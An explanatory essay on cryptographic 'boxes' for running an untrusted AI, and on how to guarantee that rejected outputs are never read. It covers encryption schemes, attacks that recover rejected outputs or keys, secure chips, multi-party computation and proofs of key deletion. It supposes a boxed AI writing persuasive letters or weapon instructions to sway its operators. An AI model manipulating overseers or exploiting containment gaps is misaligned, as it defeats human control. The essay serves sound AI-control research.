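For the box, let *x* be the AI's code and reference material, and let *f* be the procedure that runs the AI for a fixed number of steps, applies the verifier, and returns the output if it passes and a blank if it doesn't. The operators encrypt *x*, issue the key for *f*, and destroy the master key and any other secrets used in the set-up before anyone starts the run. To see a rejected output, they would need a key for a different function, which nobody can make any more.

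The box needs just one function key, which makes the problem much easier. In 2013 Shafi Goldwasser and four other cryptographers constructed functional encryption for a single function, as long as the designers fix a limit on the length of any chain of dependent steps. They relied on a lattice assumption similar to those behind homomorphic encryption. The computation runs under homomorphic encryption, and each encrypted input comes with a small single-use program that contains the homomorphic decryption key. The function key lets its holder use that program only to decrypt the encrypted value of *f*(*x*). So three years after Christiano doubted it, they showed that a restricted key of roughly the kind he wanted is possible in theory on ordinary computers.

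Building the rule into the cryptography is still far from practical. The function key adds a second layer of encryption to every step of a homomorphic computation that is already too slow for a modern AI. The functional encryption schemes that run at a reasonable speed in 2026 handle simple functions such as weighted sums, which are useful for private statistics, but they can't run an interpreter.

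### Obfuscation

An ideal obfuscated program would reveal only what people could learn by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. Barak and colleagues showed that this is impossible in general by constructing programs that reveal a secret to anyone who inputs a working copy of the program's own code. The obfuscated program is itself such a copy, so anyone who has it can learn a secret that they couldn't learn from inputs and outputs alone.

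Indistinguishability obfuscation gives a weaker guarantee. If two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. This does not directly help the operators, who want to hide a key inside one program and have no second program to compare it with.

*On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Goldwasser and Rothblum that gives one reason to think indistinguishability obfuscation helps. This method is the best obfuscation possible, in the sense that the scrambled program reveals no more than any other program of similar length that does the same job. So if anyone could write a check-then-decrypt program that hides its key, this method would hide the key too.

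The key can be hidden with a standard trick. The operators encrypt everything twice, under two unrelated keys A and B, and the restricted key is a program that decrypts only when given a proof that both copies contain the same data. One version of the program uses key A to open the first copy, and another uses key B to open the second. The two versions always give the same answer, so once the operators scramble them, nobody can tell which is which. The version with key B can't help anyone break the first copy, because it doesn't contain key A. The version with key A must be equally useless for breaking the first copy, since otherwise people could tell the two apart. The same reasoning with the keys swapped protects the second copy.

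For years nobody knew whether indistinguishability obfuscation could be based on assumptions that cryptographers trust. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) describes the construction that Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published in 2021 as a landmark, because it uses only long-studied assumptions. A large quantum computer would break these assumptions. Other candidate constructions might resist such a computer, including one based partly on a new problem called Equivocal LWE, but few people have yet tried to break such new assumptions.

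None of this is ready for use. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues needed obfuscation to secure the signature scheme in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), but they published the scheme without it because even the best current method enlarges a program too much for their purposes. They write that obfuscation with proofs of security "remains largely impractical". Less demanding methods pad a program with dummy steps and steps that cancel out. These methods have no such proofs, and researchers have already used machine learning to attack them. An institution that wanted to read a rejected output could attack them the same way.

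### Witness encryption

Witness encryption locks a message to a mathematical statement. Anyone who has a proof of the statement (the *witness*) can open the message, and if the statement is false, nobody can. For example, someone could lock a message to the statement that a certain sudoku has a solution, without knowing whether it has one.

The operators of a box could encrypt the decryption key so that unlocking it requires a witness, meaning a proof that the AI's output passes the verifier, and destroy all other copies of the key before the run. But the natural witness is the output itself, which is still encrypted. If the task were to find a number's two prime factors, somebody who already had them could unlock the key, but they would have no reason to.

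The operators could instead ask an outside party to read the verdict bit and sign it if it is "yes", and use the signature as the witness. But this party would need a key to read the verdict, which brings back the original problem. The basic guarantee of witness encryption also would not apply, because it covers only false statements. A signature is a number, and a valid signature on "yes" exists even if nobody has calculated it, so the statement that one exists is true whatever the verdict is. The operators would need a stronger version, in which people can open the message only if they have a witness. Cryptographers have reasons to doubt that this version is possible for every kind of statement.

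Ordinary witness encryption can be built from indistinguishability obfuscation, or more directly from newer lattice assumptions. Nobody has a practical scheme for general statements. Even if somebody did, witness encryption would fit the box less well than functional encryption, which needs no witness.

### Repackaging a rejected output

A restricted key that opens any encrypted output that passes the verifier would still let a determined operator read the outputs that fail. This is because people can alter homomorphic ciphertexts (encrypted messages) without decrypting them, and the whole method depends on this ability.

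Suppose the AI has written four wrong digits in answer to the question about 8,051, and an operator wants to read them. The operator knows that 83 × 97 = 8,051, so they encrypt the digits 8397. Then, without decrypting anything, they multiply each of these digits by the first bit of the rejected answer. If that bit is 1, the result is an encryption of 8397, which passes the verifier, so the restricted key decrypts it. If the bit is 0, the result is an encryption of 0000, and the key won't decrypt it. Either way, the operator learns the first bit. Each digit is four bits, so sixteen attempts reveal all four digits. About 2,000 attempts would reveal a 250-character letter anywhere in the AI's encrypted memory.

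This attack requires an answer that passes the check, which the operators don't have for an unsolved problem. But once a later run under the same keys solves the problem, they can use that answer to read all the rejected ones.

An operator might even recover the full key. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) describes how this works in an early scheme, where a ciphertext has two parts and decryption multiplies the second part by the key and adds the first. If somebody submits a ciphertext whose parts are 0 and 1, the decryption is 0 + 1 × key, which is the key. A restricted key wouldn't release this result, because the result wouldn't pass the verifier. But subtler attacks work using only the refusals. The attacker submits ciphertexts that decrypt properly under some keys and not under others, and learns a little about the key from whether each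 one is refused. According to Viand and colleagues, practical attacks of this kind exist for all the major homomorphic schemes. The operators could therefore destroy the full key before the run and reconstruct it afterwards.

### One-time programs

Both attacks depend on using the restricted key many times, so a key that works only once would block them. Cryptographers call this a one-time program, which the user can run on only one input of their choice. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced the idea in 2008. An ordinary computer can't enforce the one-use limit without special hardware, because the user can copy the program before running it.

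Quantum computers would not solve this problem, although they seem promising because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and they might have vindicated Christiano's hunch. Gupte and colleagues explain that the approach fails for *deterministic* programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Because the output is certain in advance, a user can read it while hardly changing the quantum state, then reverse the computation and start again with another input. They note that the best possible one-time security for these programs is no better than ordinary obfuscation. The recent successes are for programs with very random outputs. A program that checks an output and decrypts it is deterministic, so a quantum version would not limit the operators to one attempt.

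Quantum physics does allow a signing key that is destroyed when used, because making a signature disturbs the quantum state that contains the key. Muraleedharan and colleagues worked out the circuits for such a key, but left out the obfuscation it needs to be secure. Such a key could stop an institution from signing two conflicting verdicts, but not from decrypting two outputs.

### Checking where the output came from

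The operators don't need to limit how often the restricted key works if they can make it decrypt only the result of running the agreed program on the agreed encrypted input. Verifiable homomorphic encryption makes this possible by attaching evidence that the result came from that program and input. The procedure is as follows.

1. Before the run, the operators fix the encrypted input, the number of steps and the program, which includes the verifier and the masking.
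2. The machine runs the program. Along with the encrypted result, it produces a short proof that it carried out every step correctly.
3. The restricted key checks the proof. If the proof is invalid, the key refuses to decrypt, whatever the ciphertext contains.
4. If the proof is valid, the key decrypts the masked result.

An altered ciphertext no longer matches any proof, because the agreed computation didn't produce it. The holder can now use the restricted key any number of times and will always get the same answer.

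Viand and colleagues define security against an attacker who can submit any number of ciphertexts and see the decryption of each one that passes the check. The scheme is sound if no feasible attacker can get it to accept a ciphertext that decrypts to anything other than the correct result. This definition suits the box because a person with a restricted key can also keep trying. Viand and colleagues also found a problem in commercial uses, where a company adds its own private data to the computation and can choose it maliciously. The box avoids this problem because the operators settle all the data before the run.

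(Functional encryption for the whole run needs no separate proof. It already guarantees that the holder of the function key learns only *f*(*x*), including by tampering with the ciphertext.)

The proofs take a lot of computation to make. Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026), in *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, tested their new method on small neural networks that need between 48 and 192 multiplications of ciphertexts. They report, partly from estimates, that a proof takes on the order of minutes on a single processor thread. This is much faster than the previous method, which needed an estimated 25 seconds on 48 threads for one multiplication. Each ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers, but a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it writes. Their method is also designed for approximate arithmetic, which works well for neural networks, but a proof checker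 has to get every bit right.

### A chip that erases the key

An institution that wanted to build a box now could replace the restricted key with a tamper-resistant chip. The chip generates the two keys internally and publishes only the public one. It also signs a statement identifying the program it is running, a process called attestation. Any change to the program changes the statement, so outsiders can check that the chip is running the program they agreed to. The operators encrypt the AI with the public key, run it on ordinary machines, and pass the result to the chip. The program on the chip decrypts the verdict, then either releases the output or erases the decryption key. If the key exists only in memory that empties when the power fails, a power failure erases the key just as a failed check would.

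In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) use such a chip to protect a fixed rule checker that sits between an AI and the machinery it controls, such as a car's brakes and steering. The chip checks the signature on each piece of software before it starts, so the AI can't replace the rule checker. They calculate that if each of the world's 8 billion people had a 128-core processor, finding a 256-bit key by trial and error would take about 6 × 10^47 years. The key's length protects against mathematical attacks, but their security claims explicitly exclude attacks on the hardware.

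Attacks on the hardware are the main concern for a destruction rule, because the institution tempted to read the rejected output may own the chip. It could then work on the chip in a laboratory for as long as it likes. Chips of this kind have a poor record against attackers with physical access. Researchers have extracted secrets by measuring a chip's power consumption, disturbing its voltage and tapping its connection to memory. In 2023 Viand and colleagues wrote that attacks had cast doubt on whether such chips can keep data secret, but that attestation had mostly held up. In 2025, however, academic teams used cheap equipment to extract attestation keys from widely used server processors. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one.

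The chip's maker also has to be honest, as does anyone who can sign new software for it. The design by Wang and colleagues lets people sign updated rules, which is sensible for a car. With a boxed AI, an update that replaced "erase the key" with "keep the key" would end the protection, so the chip would have to refuse all updates once the run begins.

### Dividing the secret among several parties

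The operators can also set up the system so that no single party ever has a key. In secure multi-party computation, several parties jointly run a program on data that none of them can see. Terrisse published the 2023 plan for a cryptographic box and later found a flaw in the encryption it relied on. In July 2026, Terrisse proposed using multi-party computation instead of homomorphic encryption. In a comment under Christiano's post, Terrisse argued that multi-party computation is much faster and does not depend on any unproven assumption about what computers can't do.

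It works by splitting each secret number into shares. Suppose the secret is 5. Its owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3*x*. Three parties receive the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and see that it starts at 5. One party alone learns nothing, because lines with any starting point pass through its one height. (For this to be exactly true, real schemes use remainders after division by a prime number, or a similar finite system.)

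If the owner shares a second secret, 4, using the line 4 + 6*x*, the parties receive 10, 16 and 22. If each party adds its two shares, they get 18, 27 and 36, which lie on a line that starts at 9, the sum of the secrets. If each multiplies its shares instead, they get 80, 176 and 308, which lie on a curve that starts at 20, the product. Reconstructing the curve takes all three points, so after each multiplication the parties exchange random-looking numbers to turn it back into a line. As with homomorphic encryption, addition and multiplication are enough to run any program of a fixed length. With only two parties, secure multiplication would have to rely on unproven assumptions.

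At the end of the run, the three parties have shares of the output and separate shares of the verdict. They pool their shares of the verdict, which reveals nothing about the output. If the verdict is yes, they pool their shares of the output too; otherwise they delete them. Only two of the three need to delete their shares, since the last share is useless even to someone with unlimited computing power. But any two parties who conspire can read both the rejected output and the AI's code.

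A larger group makes conspiracy harder. If *n* parties share each secret on a curve of degree *t*, any *t* + 1 of them can read it, and *n* − *t* deletions make it unrecoverable. The parties can multiply secrets only if *n* is at least 2*t* + 1. With seven parties and *t* = 3, four would have to conspire to read a rejected output, and four honest deletions would prevent this.

Terrisse's own version does not enforce a destruction rule. It is meant to stop the AI from affecting the machines it runs on, each of which handles only random-looking numbers. After the run, the parties send all their shares back to the person who supplied the program. That person opens the result, and is therefore a key holder like any other. To enforce the rule, the parties would have to keep their shares of the output until they had seen the verdict.

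The method has been tried only on a very small scale. Terrisse's demonstration ran Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, about three times slower than normal, but all three parties were lists of numbers inside one program. Real parties would have to wait repeatedly for one another's messages during the computation, and Terrisse suggests keeping their machines at least a kilometre apart to prevent hidden signals between them. The basic method also assumes that everyone follows the instructions. Versions that tolerate cheating need more parties or more messages.

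*FHE Can't Save Us*, a LessWrong post from 2024, discusses combining this approach with homomorphic encryption. Each of *n* trusted parties, perhaps representing different countries, holds a piece of the decryption key, and at least *m* of them must agree to decrypt anything. Each party can apply its piece to just the verdict bit, so the full key never has to exist in one place. The post also comes close to stating the destruction rule. In its design, a model that fails the check is deleted, and the operators learn only that it failed. But deleting the model gives no protection if the key survives and someone has kept an encrypted copy.

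Several parties could also set up a restricted key together. If each contributes part of the master key and erases that part before the run, one honest party may be enough to prevent anyone from rebuilding the key. This seems to be the strongest arrangement in principle, because it relies on honesty only before there is any output to read. For now, though, only chips and divided secrets are practical enough to try, and with either one, somebody determined enough could still open a rejected output.

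| Method | What people have during the run | What it rests on | Whom outsiders must trust | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full key and a promise | The full decryption key | A lattice assumption | The key holder, after the verdict | Works for small programs |
| Functional encryption | A function key that covers the whole run | A lattice assumption, if there is only one function | Whoever sets it up, before the run | Practical only for simple functions |
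| Obfuscated restricted key | A scrambled program with the key inside | Indistinguishability obfuscation, plus a proof of where the output came from | Whoever sets it up, before the run | Theory only |
| Witness encryption | The key, locked to a statement | Obfuscation or newer lattice assumptions, and a stronger version if the witness is a signature | Whoever sets it up, and whoever signs the verdict | No practical general scheme |
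| One-time program | A program that works once | Special hardware, since quantum states fail for deterministic programs | The maker of the hardware | No purely quantum version can work for the box |
| Verifiable homomorphic encryption (an addition to a restricted key) | A way to check the proof | A sound proof system | Whoever fixes the program and input | Proofs for small neural networks take minutes |
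| Tamper-resistant chip | A chip with the key inside | The difficulty of breaking into the chip | The chip's maker, and anyone who can get at the chip | On sale, with a history of successful attacks |
| Multi-party computation | One share for each party | Too few parties conspiring to reconstruct the secret | Enough of the parties, including after the verdict | Works for small programs |

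## How can anyone know that the key is gone?

Every way of enforcing the destruction rule relies on deleting a secret, either before the run or after the verdict. An inspector can watch a technician wipe a chip or shred a drive. But copying digital data leaves the original unchanged, so the inspector can't tell whether the technician copied the key earlier.

A cleverer test would not help, because a dishonest key holder can pass any test that an honest one can. The dishonest key holder could copy the key onto a second device, hide that device, and then follow the test procedure with the first. The inspector would see exactly what an honest key holder would show them.

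In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a limited exception. Their inspector sends a device enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks for a calculation that requires all of the data. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that answers correctly must have overwritten its previous contents. This works for a small sensor with a known amount of memory and no way to send data elsewhere. To apply it to an institution, the inspector would have to fill every drive and phone in the building. Even that would miss a copy on paper, since a 256-bit key can be written as 64 hexadecimal characters.

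Software can't get around this by destroying itself. Vitalik Buterin points out in *Obfuscation* (2026) that even a perfectly obfuscated program can be copied, so it can't do anything that depends on keeping track of what has already happened. A restricted key built as an obfuscated program can block decryption of a rejected output, but it can't erase itself afterwards, so it has to be safe for the operators to keep forever.

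### What has to be destroyed

The key is only one of the things from which somebody could recover a rejected output. The full list is longer:

- the decryption key, including working copies in the memory of any machine that used it;
- the random seed from which a computer generated the key, because anyone who runs the same procedure on the same seed gets the same key;
- backups of the key or the seed, which many institutions make automatically;
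- the encrypted output, along with the AI's encrypted memory, which may contain the same text;
- the AI program and the material that the operators gave it.

If the AI program survives, destroying everything else achieves little. A computer that runs the same program on the same data, with the same random numbers, produces the same output. An operator could therefore generate a new pair of keys, encrypt the AI again, repeat the run, and decrypt the result without any verifier. Different random numbers might change the wording, but an AI that tried to send a letter the first time would probably try again.

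Christiano's protocol destroys Hal before anything examines its output. But the story in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* begins when somebody arrives with Hal's design, and that person presumably still has it. A modern AI model is a large file that its developer may keep on thousands of servers. The developer also has the training data and code, which could produce a similar model. The destruction rule therefore suits only an AI that the operators are willing to lose after a single failed check. It offers very little protection if the same model is also answering questions for the public.

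### How organisations erase keys

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) sets out how organisations should wipe storage devices. The US standards agency NIST published it in September 2025 to replace a 2014 version. The public draft of July 2025 defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data on a device "infeasible for a given level of effort". This definition covers only the data on that device, not copies somebody has already made elsewhere.

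One technique in the guide, cryptographic erase, resembles the destruction rule. The drive uses an internal key to encrypt everything it stores. To wipe the drive, the owner tells it to overwrite the key, which takes moments even if the drive holds many terabytes. The 2014 version recommended this only if the drive had encrypted the data from the start and the owner could be sure that no copy of the key would survive. According to NIST (2025), the new version covers more types of key and clarifies when an organisation may rely on the technique for keys managed outside the device. The key to a box belongs in that doubtful category unless it has stayed inside one device since it was created.

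According to NIST's summary of the changes, the new guide also covers how an organisation can come to trust a vendor's method of erasing data. One reason for caution is that when Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego tested the erase commands built into a dozen solid-state drives in 2011, one drive reported success but left all of its data intact.

Certified hardware gives better evidence. NIST's guide refers readers to ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard for devices that store keys, for the details of erasing a key. At all but the lowest of the standard's four security levels, the device must overwrite its keys itself and signal when it has finished. An independent laboratory tests the design, but the certificate doesn't cover what an owner does with a particular device. Many devices let the owner make an encrypted backup of the keys, since most owners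 worry far more about losing a key than about keeping one too long.

From 2010 to 2018, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, used a key to sign the top level of the domain name system. In 2019 staff deleted it from the hardware at ICANN's two secure sites, in Virginia and California, at filmed ceremonies with outside witnesses. The witnesses could see the devices report the deletion, but nothing they saw that day could rule out a copy. To be confident that nobody had one, they had to rely on the safes, sealed bags and logs ICANN had used to guard the key for nine years.

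### Ceremonies with many participants

The developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash had to convince strangers that a secret number was gone before anyone would trust its coins. Zcash lets people prove that a payment is valid without revealing who paid whom or how much. The proofs rely on a list of public numbers calculated from the secret one. Anyone who knew the secret could forge proofs and create counterfeit coins without being detected, so the developers called it "toxic waste". They arranged for several people to calculate the public numbers together without any of them knowing the secret.

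A small example shows how this works. Start with the number 2, and after every step keep only the remainder after division by 23.

1. The first participant secretly picks 3, raises 2 to the third power, publishes the result, 8, and deletes the 3.
2. The second secretly picks 5 and raises 8 to the fifth power. This leaves 16, which they publish before deleting the 5.
3. The third secretly picks 2, squares 16 to get 256, publishes the remainder, 3, and deletes the 2.

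The final number is 2 raised to the power of 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, and 30 is the toxic waste. No one has ever written it down. If the second participant deletes the 5, the other two can pool what they know and learn only that the secret is six times an unknown number. One honest participant is therefore enough, even if all the others conspire. In a real ceremony the numbers are so large that no ordinary computer could work backwards from the published results, but a large quantum computer could, even if everyone had deleted their part.

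Six people in different places performed the first Zcash ceremony over a weekend in October 2016. Each did the secret calculations on a computer without a network connection and used DVDs to carry the results to a second computer. One of them, the software developer Peter Todd, destroyed his computer with a blowtorch. Another, Edward Snowden, used a false name and revealed his role in 2022. The procedure went round the group several times, so the participants had to hold on to their secrets until the end.

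The second ceremony began in November 2017 and had 87 participants, who could each contribute once and delete their secret immediately. More than 90 people contributed to a further stage in 2018. Andrew Miller and Ryan Pierce took a Geiger counter and a piece of graphite from Chernobyl up in a small plane and used the radioactive decay to generate their random numbers, which left no seed that anyone could reuse. Ethereum's 2023 ceremony received more than 141,000 contributions between January and August, mostly from ordinary web browsers, which collected randomness from mouse movements and typing.

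Observers could check that each published number followed correctly from the one before it, and that each contributor knew the secret they had used. They could not check that any contributor had deleted their secret, or that the 141,000 contributions each came from a different person. But anyone who doubted the others could take part and delete their own secret, and then they did not need to trust anyone else to delete theirs.

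Even a perfect deletion would not have protected the first version of Zcash. In March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, discovered that the published record of the 2016 ceremony included numbers that should have been left out. Anyone who understood the mistake could use them to forge proofs without the toxic waste. The company took the record offline, fixed the flaw that October, and disclosed the flaw in February 2019. It found no sign that anyone had counterfeited coins.

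How much of this applies to the box depends on when the operators can give up the full key. If they have a restricted key that covers the whole run, they can destroy the full key before the AI writes anything, and an ordinary ceremony would be enough. Worried outsiders could take part, as they did in Ethereum's ceremony.

If the operators need the full key to decrypt the verdict, the participants have to keep their pieces until the verdict arrives. If decryption requires every piece, one honest deletion is still enough to make a rejected output unreadable, but the honest participant now has to delete their piece when others may want to read that output. A lost piece would also make an output that passed the check unreadable. If each of 100 participants has a 1% chance of losing their piece or failing to turn up, all 100 pieces will be available only about 37% of the time. The operators can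 avoid this by letting any 60 of the 100 decrypt, but then at least 41 participants have to delete their pieces after a rejection, and the public can't count the deletions.

### Quantum certificates of deletion

The argument that nobody can prove a deletion assumes that the key holder can make a copy first. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and in 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this to design a way to encrypt a message so that its holder can prove they deleted it.

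The scheme uses qubits, the quantum version of bits. A sender can store a bit in a qubit in one of two ways, which we can call upright and diagonal. Measuring the qubit the same way returns the bit, but measuring it the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit.

Suppose the sender wants to encrypt the bit 1 using four qubits. They store 1 and 0 upright in the first and third qubits, and 0 and 1 diagonally in the second and fourth. The two upright bits add up to 1, and the sender adds this to the message (counting 1 + 1 as 0) to get 0. The sender gives the holder the four qubits and this 0. The key is the list of which qubits are upright.

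A holder who receives the key measures the first and third qubits upright, finds 1 and 0, and recovers the message. To delete the message, a holder who has not received the key measures all four qubits diagonally and reports the results. The sender checks that the second and fourth results are 0 and 1. Measuring the first and third qubits diagonally gives random results and destroys their upright bits, so the holder could no longer read the message even if the sender published the key.

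A cheater who measured all four qubits upright, hoping to read the message later, would have to guess the two diagonal bits and would pass the check only a quarter of the time. With 100 diagonal qubits, the chance of passing would be about one in 10^30. A cheater could also measure just a few of the qubits upright, so the full scheme spreads the message over many qubits to ensure that a few stolen bits reveal nothing.

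This proves that the *ciphertext* is gone, but only if the holder did not have the key. Somebody with the key could measure each qubit in the right way, read the message, and still report the correct diagonal bits. In 2022 Alexander Poremba extended the idea to homomorphic encryption, and James Bartusek and Dakshita Khurana showed how to ensure that even unlimited computing power could not recover the message after a valid deletion.

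In 2023, Orestis Chardouvelis and colleagues came closer to what the box needs by designing a decryption key for homomorphic encryption that is a quantum state, and whose holder can produce a certificate proving that they have deleted it. The key holder could decrypt the verdict bit with it, then delete it if the verdict is no. However, decrypting a definite answer hardly disturbs the key, so the holder could also decrypt the rejected output before deleting the key and still produce a valid certificate. The certificate would guarantee only that they could not decrypt anything else afterwards. To prevent this, someone else would have to keep the encrypted output from the key holder until the key is deleted.

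None of this is close to practical use. Existing devices can prepare and measure single qubits of the kind in the example, but the holder would also have to store thousands of them reliably until the verdict. A homomorphic version would have to run the whole AI on a quantum computer far more capable than any that exists in 2026. The theory is advancing faster than the hardware. In July 2026 two teams, working separately with the same AI model, posted proofs about unclonable encryption, which prevents anyone from splitting one encrypted message into two readable ones. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that the proofs appeared about three hours apart and cover a single bit, sent once.

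### If somebody later breaks the encryption

The encrypted output still contains the original information after the key holder destroys the key. The public key and the ciphertext together fit only one message, and anyone who could solve the underlying mathematical problem fast enough could find it. If someone can do this in twenty years, destroying the key will only have delayed them from reading the output. Encryption was attractive partly because deleting a short key would make every stray copy in backups and logs unreadable, but those copies stay unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption.

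Spies already plan for such delays. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged government agencies to upgrade their encryption and warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA was reacting to weaknesses that AI companies had disclosed to it privately. As of 5 December, nobody had publicly broken any encryption in use, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026).

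A cryptographic scheme can lose much of its strength even after experts have examined it for years. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for signing messages that was a candidate for a US standard and had passed two rounds of expert review. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack, which improves on earlier ones, in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the work needed to recover a key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The attack remains impractical against the larger versions, but their designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security. On Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green is especially concerned that the model needed no fundamentally new mathematics and only applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had.

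HAWK and homomorphic encryption rely on different lattice problems. HAWK uses a version of the lattice isomorphism problem, in which an attacker has to recognise a known grid from a disguised description of it. In a two-dimensional example, the grid is all the points with whole-number coordinates, and the key's owner secretly chooses two arrows that generate it, say (2, 1) and (1, 1). The public key contains only the arrows' squared lengths, 5 and 2, and the number 3, which comes from multiplying matching coordinates and adding (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) and fixes the angle between the arrows. An attacker has to find arrows on the grid that fit these measurements. This is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK uses hundreds or thousands. Claude's attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's particular lattice.

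Most homomorphic encryption relies on learning with errors (LWE), a problem in which small errors added to calculations hide a secret. Suppose the secret key is 7, and we keep remainders after division by 100. To encrypt a bit, we pick a random number, say 23, and multiply it by the key to get 161, which leaves 61. We add a small error, say 2, and then add 50 if the bit is 1. This gives 113, which leaves 13, so the ciphertext is the pair 23 and 13. Somebody with the key can recompute 61 from 23 and subtract it from 13 to get −48, which is the same as 52 in this system. This is close to 50, so the bit is 1. Without the errors, an attacker could use school algebra to find the key from a few such pairs. Nobody knows a practical way to find it when the errors are included and the key consists of hundreds of numbers.

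The symmetry that Claude found in HAWK's lattice doesn't help solve these noisy equations, and Anthropic states that the attack does not affect lattice-based encryption in general, so the July result doesn't directly weaken the box. But it does show that a model can find in days what reviewers missed for two years, and HAWK was not an isolated case. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five AI models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve full-strength ones.

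Results published later in 2026 are more relevant to the box's encryption. Plain LWE is slow, so most practical homomorphic schemes use Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, versions in which the numbers follow a regular pattern that saves space and time. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that exploits this pattern to attack some of these versions. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, explains that the security of these systems would grow much more slowly with their size than people had believed. At the sizes in use, however, the algorithm is far slower than older attacks. Researchers told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that it would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, more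 than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*, Buterin sorted the homomorphic schemes by how the discovery affects them. The efficient ones, such as BFV and CKKS, use the patterned versions, while a much slower one called GSW uses plain LWE and is unaffected. The operators of a box could choose GSW for safety, but the box would then run even more slowly.

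An attack that runs on ordinary computers is a nearer concern. *Careful with the Ring* (Hou and Jiang, 2026) studies homomorphic schemes that save time by using a secret key made mostly of zeros. Its method also exploits the regular pattern, and makes the best known attack up to about 8,000 times faster. Of the 16 published settings it examines, 12 can now be broken in fewer than 2^128 steps, the usual security target. The attack is still too slow to carry out, but those 12 settings have less margin than the people who chose them believed.

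Plain LWE also seemed at risk in August 2026, when Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s helped start the field of quantum algorithms, announced a fast quantum method for a related problem. The method would have broken LWE too. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) follows the attempts to verify it until the middle of the month, when three researchers proved that it could not work. During those weeks, anyone with a copy of a box's output would have had good reason to keep it.

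The operators should therefore destroy the ciphertext as well as the key. They can also store everything the run produces on drives encrypted with AES, the most widely used cipher for stored data, and erase the drives' keys too. Green expects ciphers like AES to withstand AI better than public-key encryption, because their designers can make them as messy as they like. Claude has also improved an attack on AES, but only on a version with seven of its ten rounds of scrambling, and the attack would require the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. Encrypting the drives doesn't protect against copies made before the data reached them.

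If someone broke the encryption years later, the harm would depend on how long the rejected output stays dangerous. A letter written to persuade the operators in 2026 may no longer be persuasive by 2046, and by then there may be far more capable AIs than the one that wrote it. Instructions for making a weapon would probably stay dangerous for longer.

### Deleting shares instead of a key

The operators can avoid relying on a guess about future mathematics if they divide the secret among several parties, as in multi-party computation. In the earlier example, the secret 5 is the starting point of the line 5 + 3*x*, and three parties hold the values 8, 11 and 14. This time, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17, which leaves the three shares unchanged. Suppose the first and third parties delete their shares after a verdict of no, and somebody later obtains the remaining share,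 11.

If the secret was 5, the slope of the line was 3. If the secret was 6, a slope of 11 would give the same share, because 6 + 11 × 2 = 28, which leaves 11 when divided by 17. If the secret was 0, a slope of 14 would also give that share. Each of the 17 possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, and whoever drew the line picked the slope at random, so the remaining share gives no reason to prefer one secret over another. A faster computer or a mathematical breakthrough can't change this, because the information needed to identify the secret no longer exists anywhere.

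The parties must delete their shares of the AI's code and memory as well as its output, because they could use the code and memory to repeat the run. Deleting a share is as impossible to prove as deleting a key, so an outsider still has to trust that enough of the parties deleted everything.

The guarantee also fails if the shares were sent over the internet under ordinary encryption. An eavesdropper who recorded the traffic could wait until somebody breaks that encryption, then read the shares and reconstruct the secret, even if every party had deleted its own copy. To prevent this, the parties would need couriers to bring them the first shares on physical drives, along with random keys as long as all the messages they will exchange during the run. They would use each part of those keys once and then destroy it. This method, called the one-time pad, doesn't depend on any unproven assumption,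 but for a large AI the couriers would have to carry an enormous amount of data.

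## Why would an institution want to keep the key?

An institution can sincerely promise to destroy the key and still prefer to keep it once the verifier has rejected an output. The promise is useful before the run because it reassures regulators and gives the AI no reason to write a message to people who will never read it. By the time the verifier rejects the output, the regulators have given their permission and the AI has finished writing, so the institution already has both benefits. Destroying the key would then mean losing access to an encrypted file that might be worth billions.

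The usual example of the commitment problem is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens although their song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster explains that people bind themselves against passion, changes in what they want, and two kinds of time-inconsistency. One comes from giving too much weight to the near future, and the other from dealing with people who anticipate what you will do.

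Any of these could affect a key holder. A team that has worked on a disease for years may be too excited to weigh the risks, and a new owner may not share the founders' caution. A key holder may also care more about a bonus due this year than about a disaster in ten years. But the last of Elster's reasons applies even to calm people who never change their aims.

### Promises that stop being optimal

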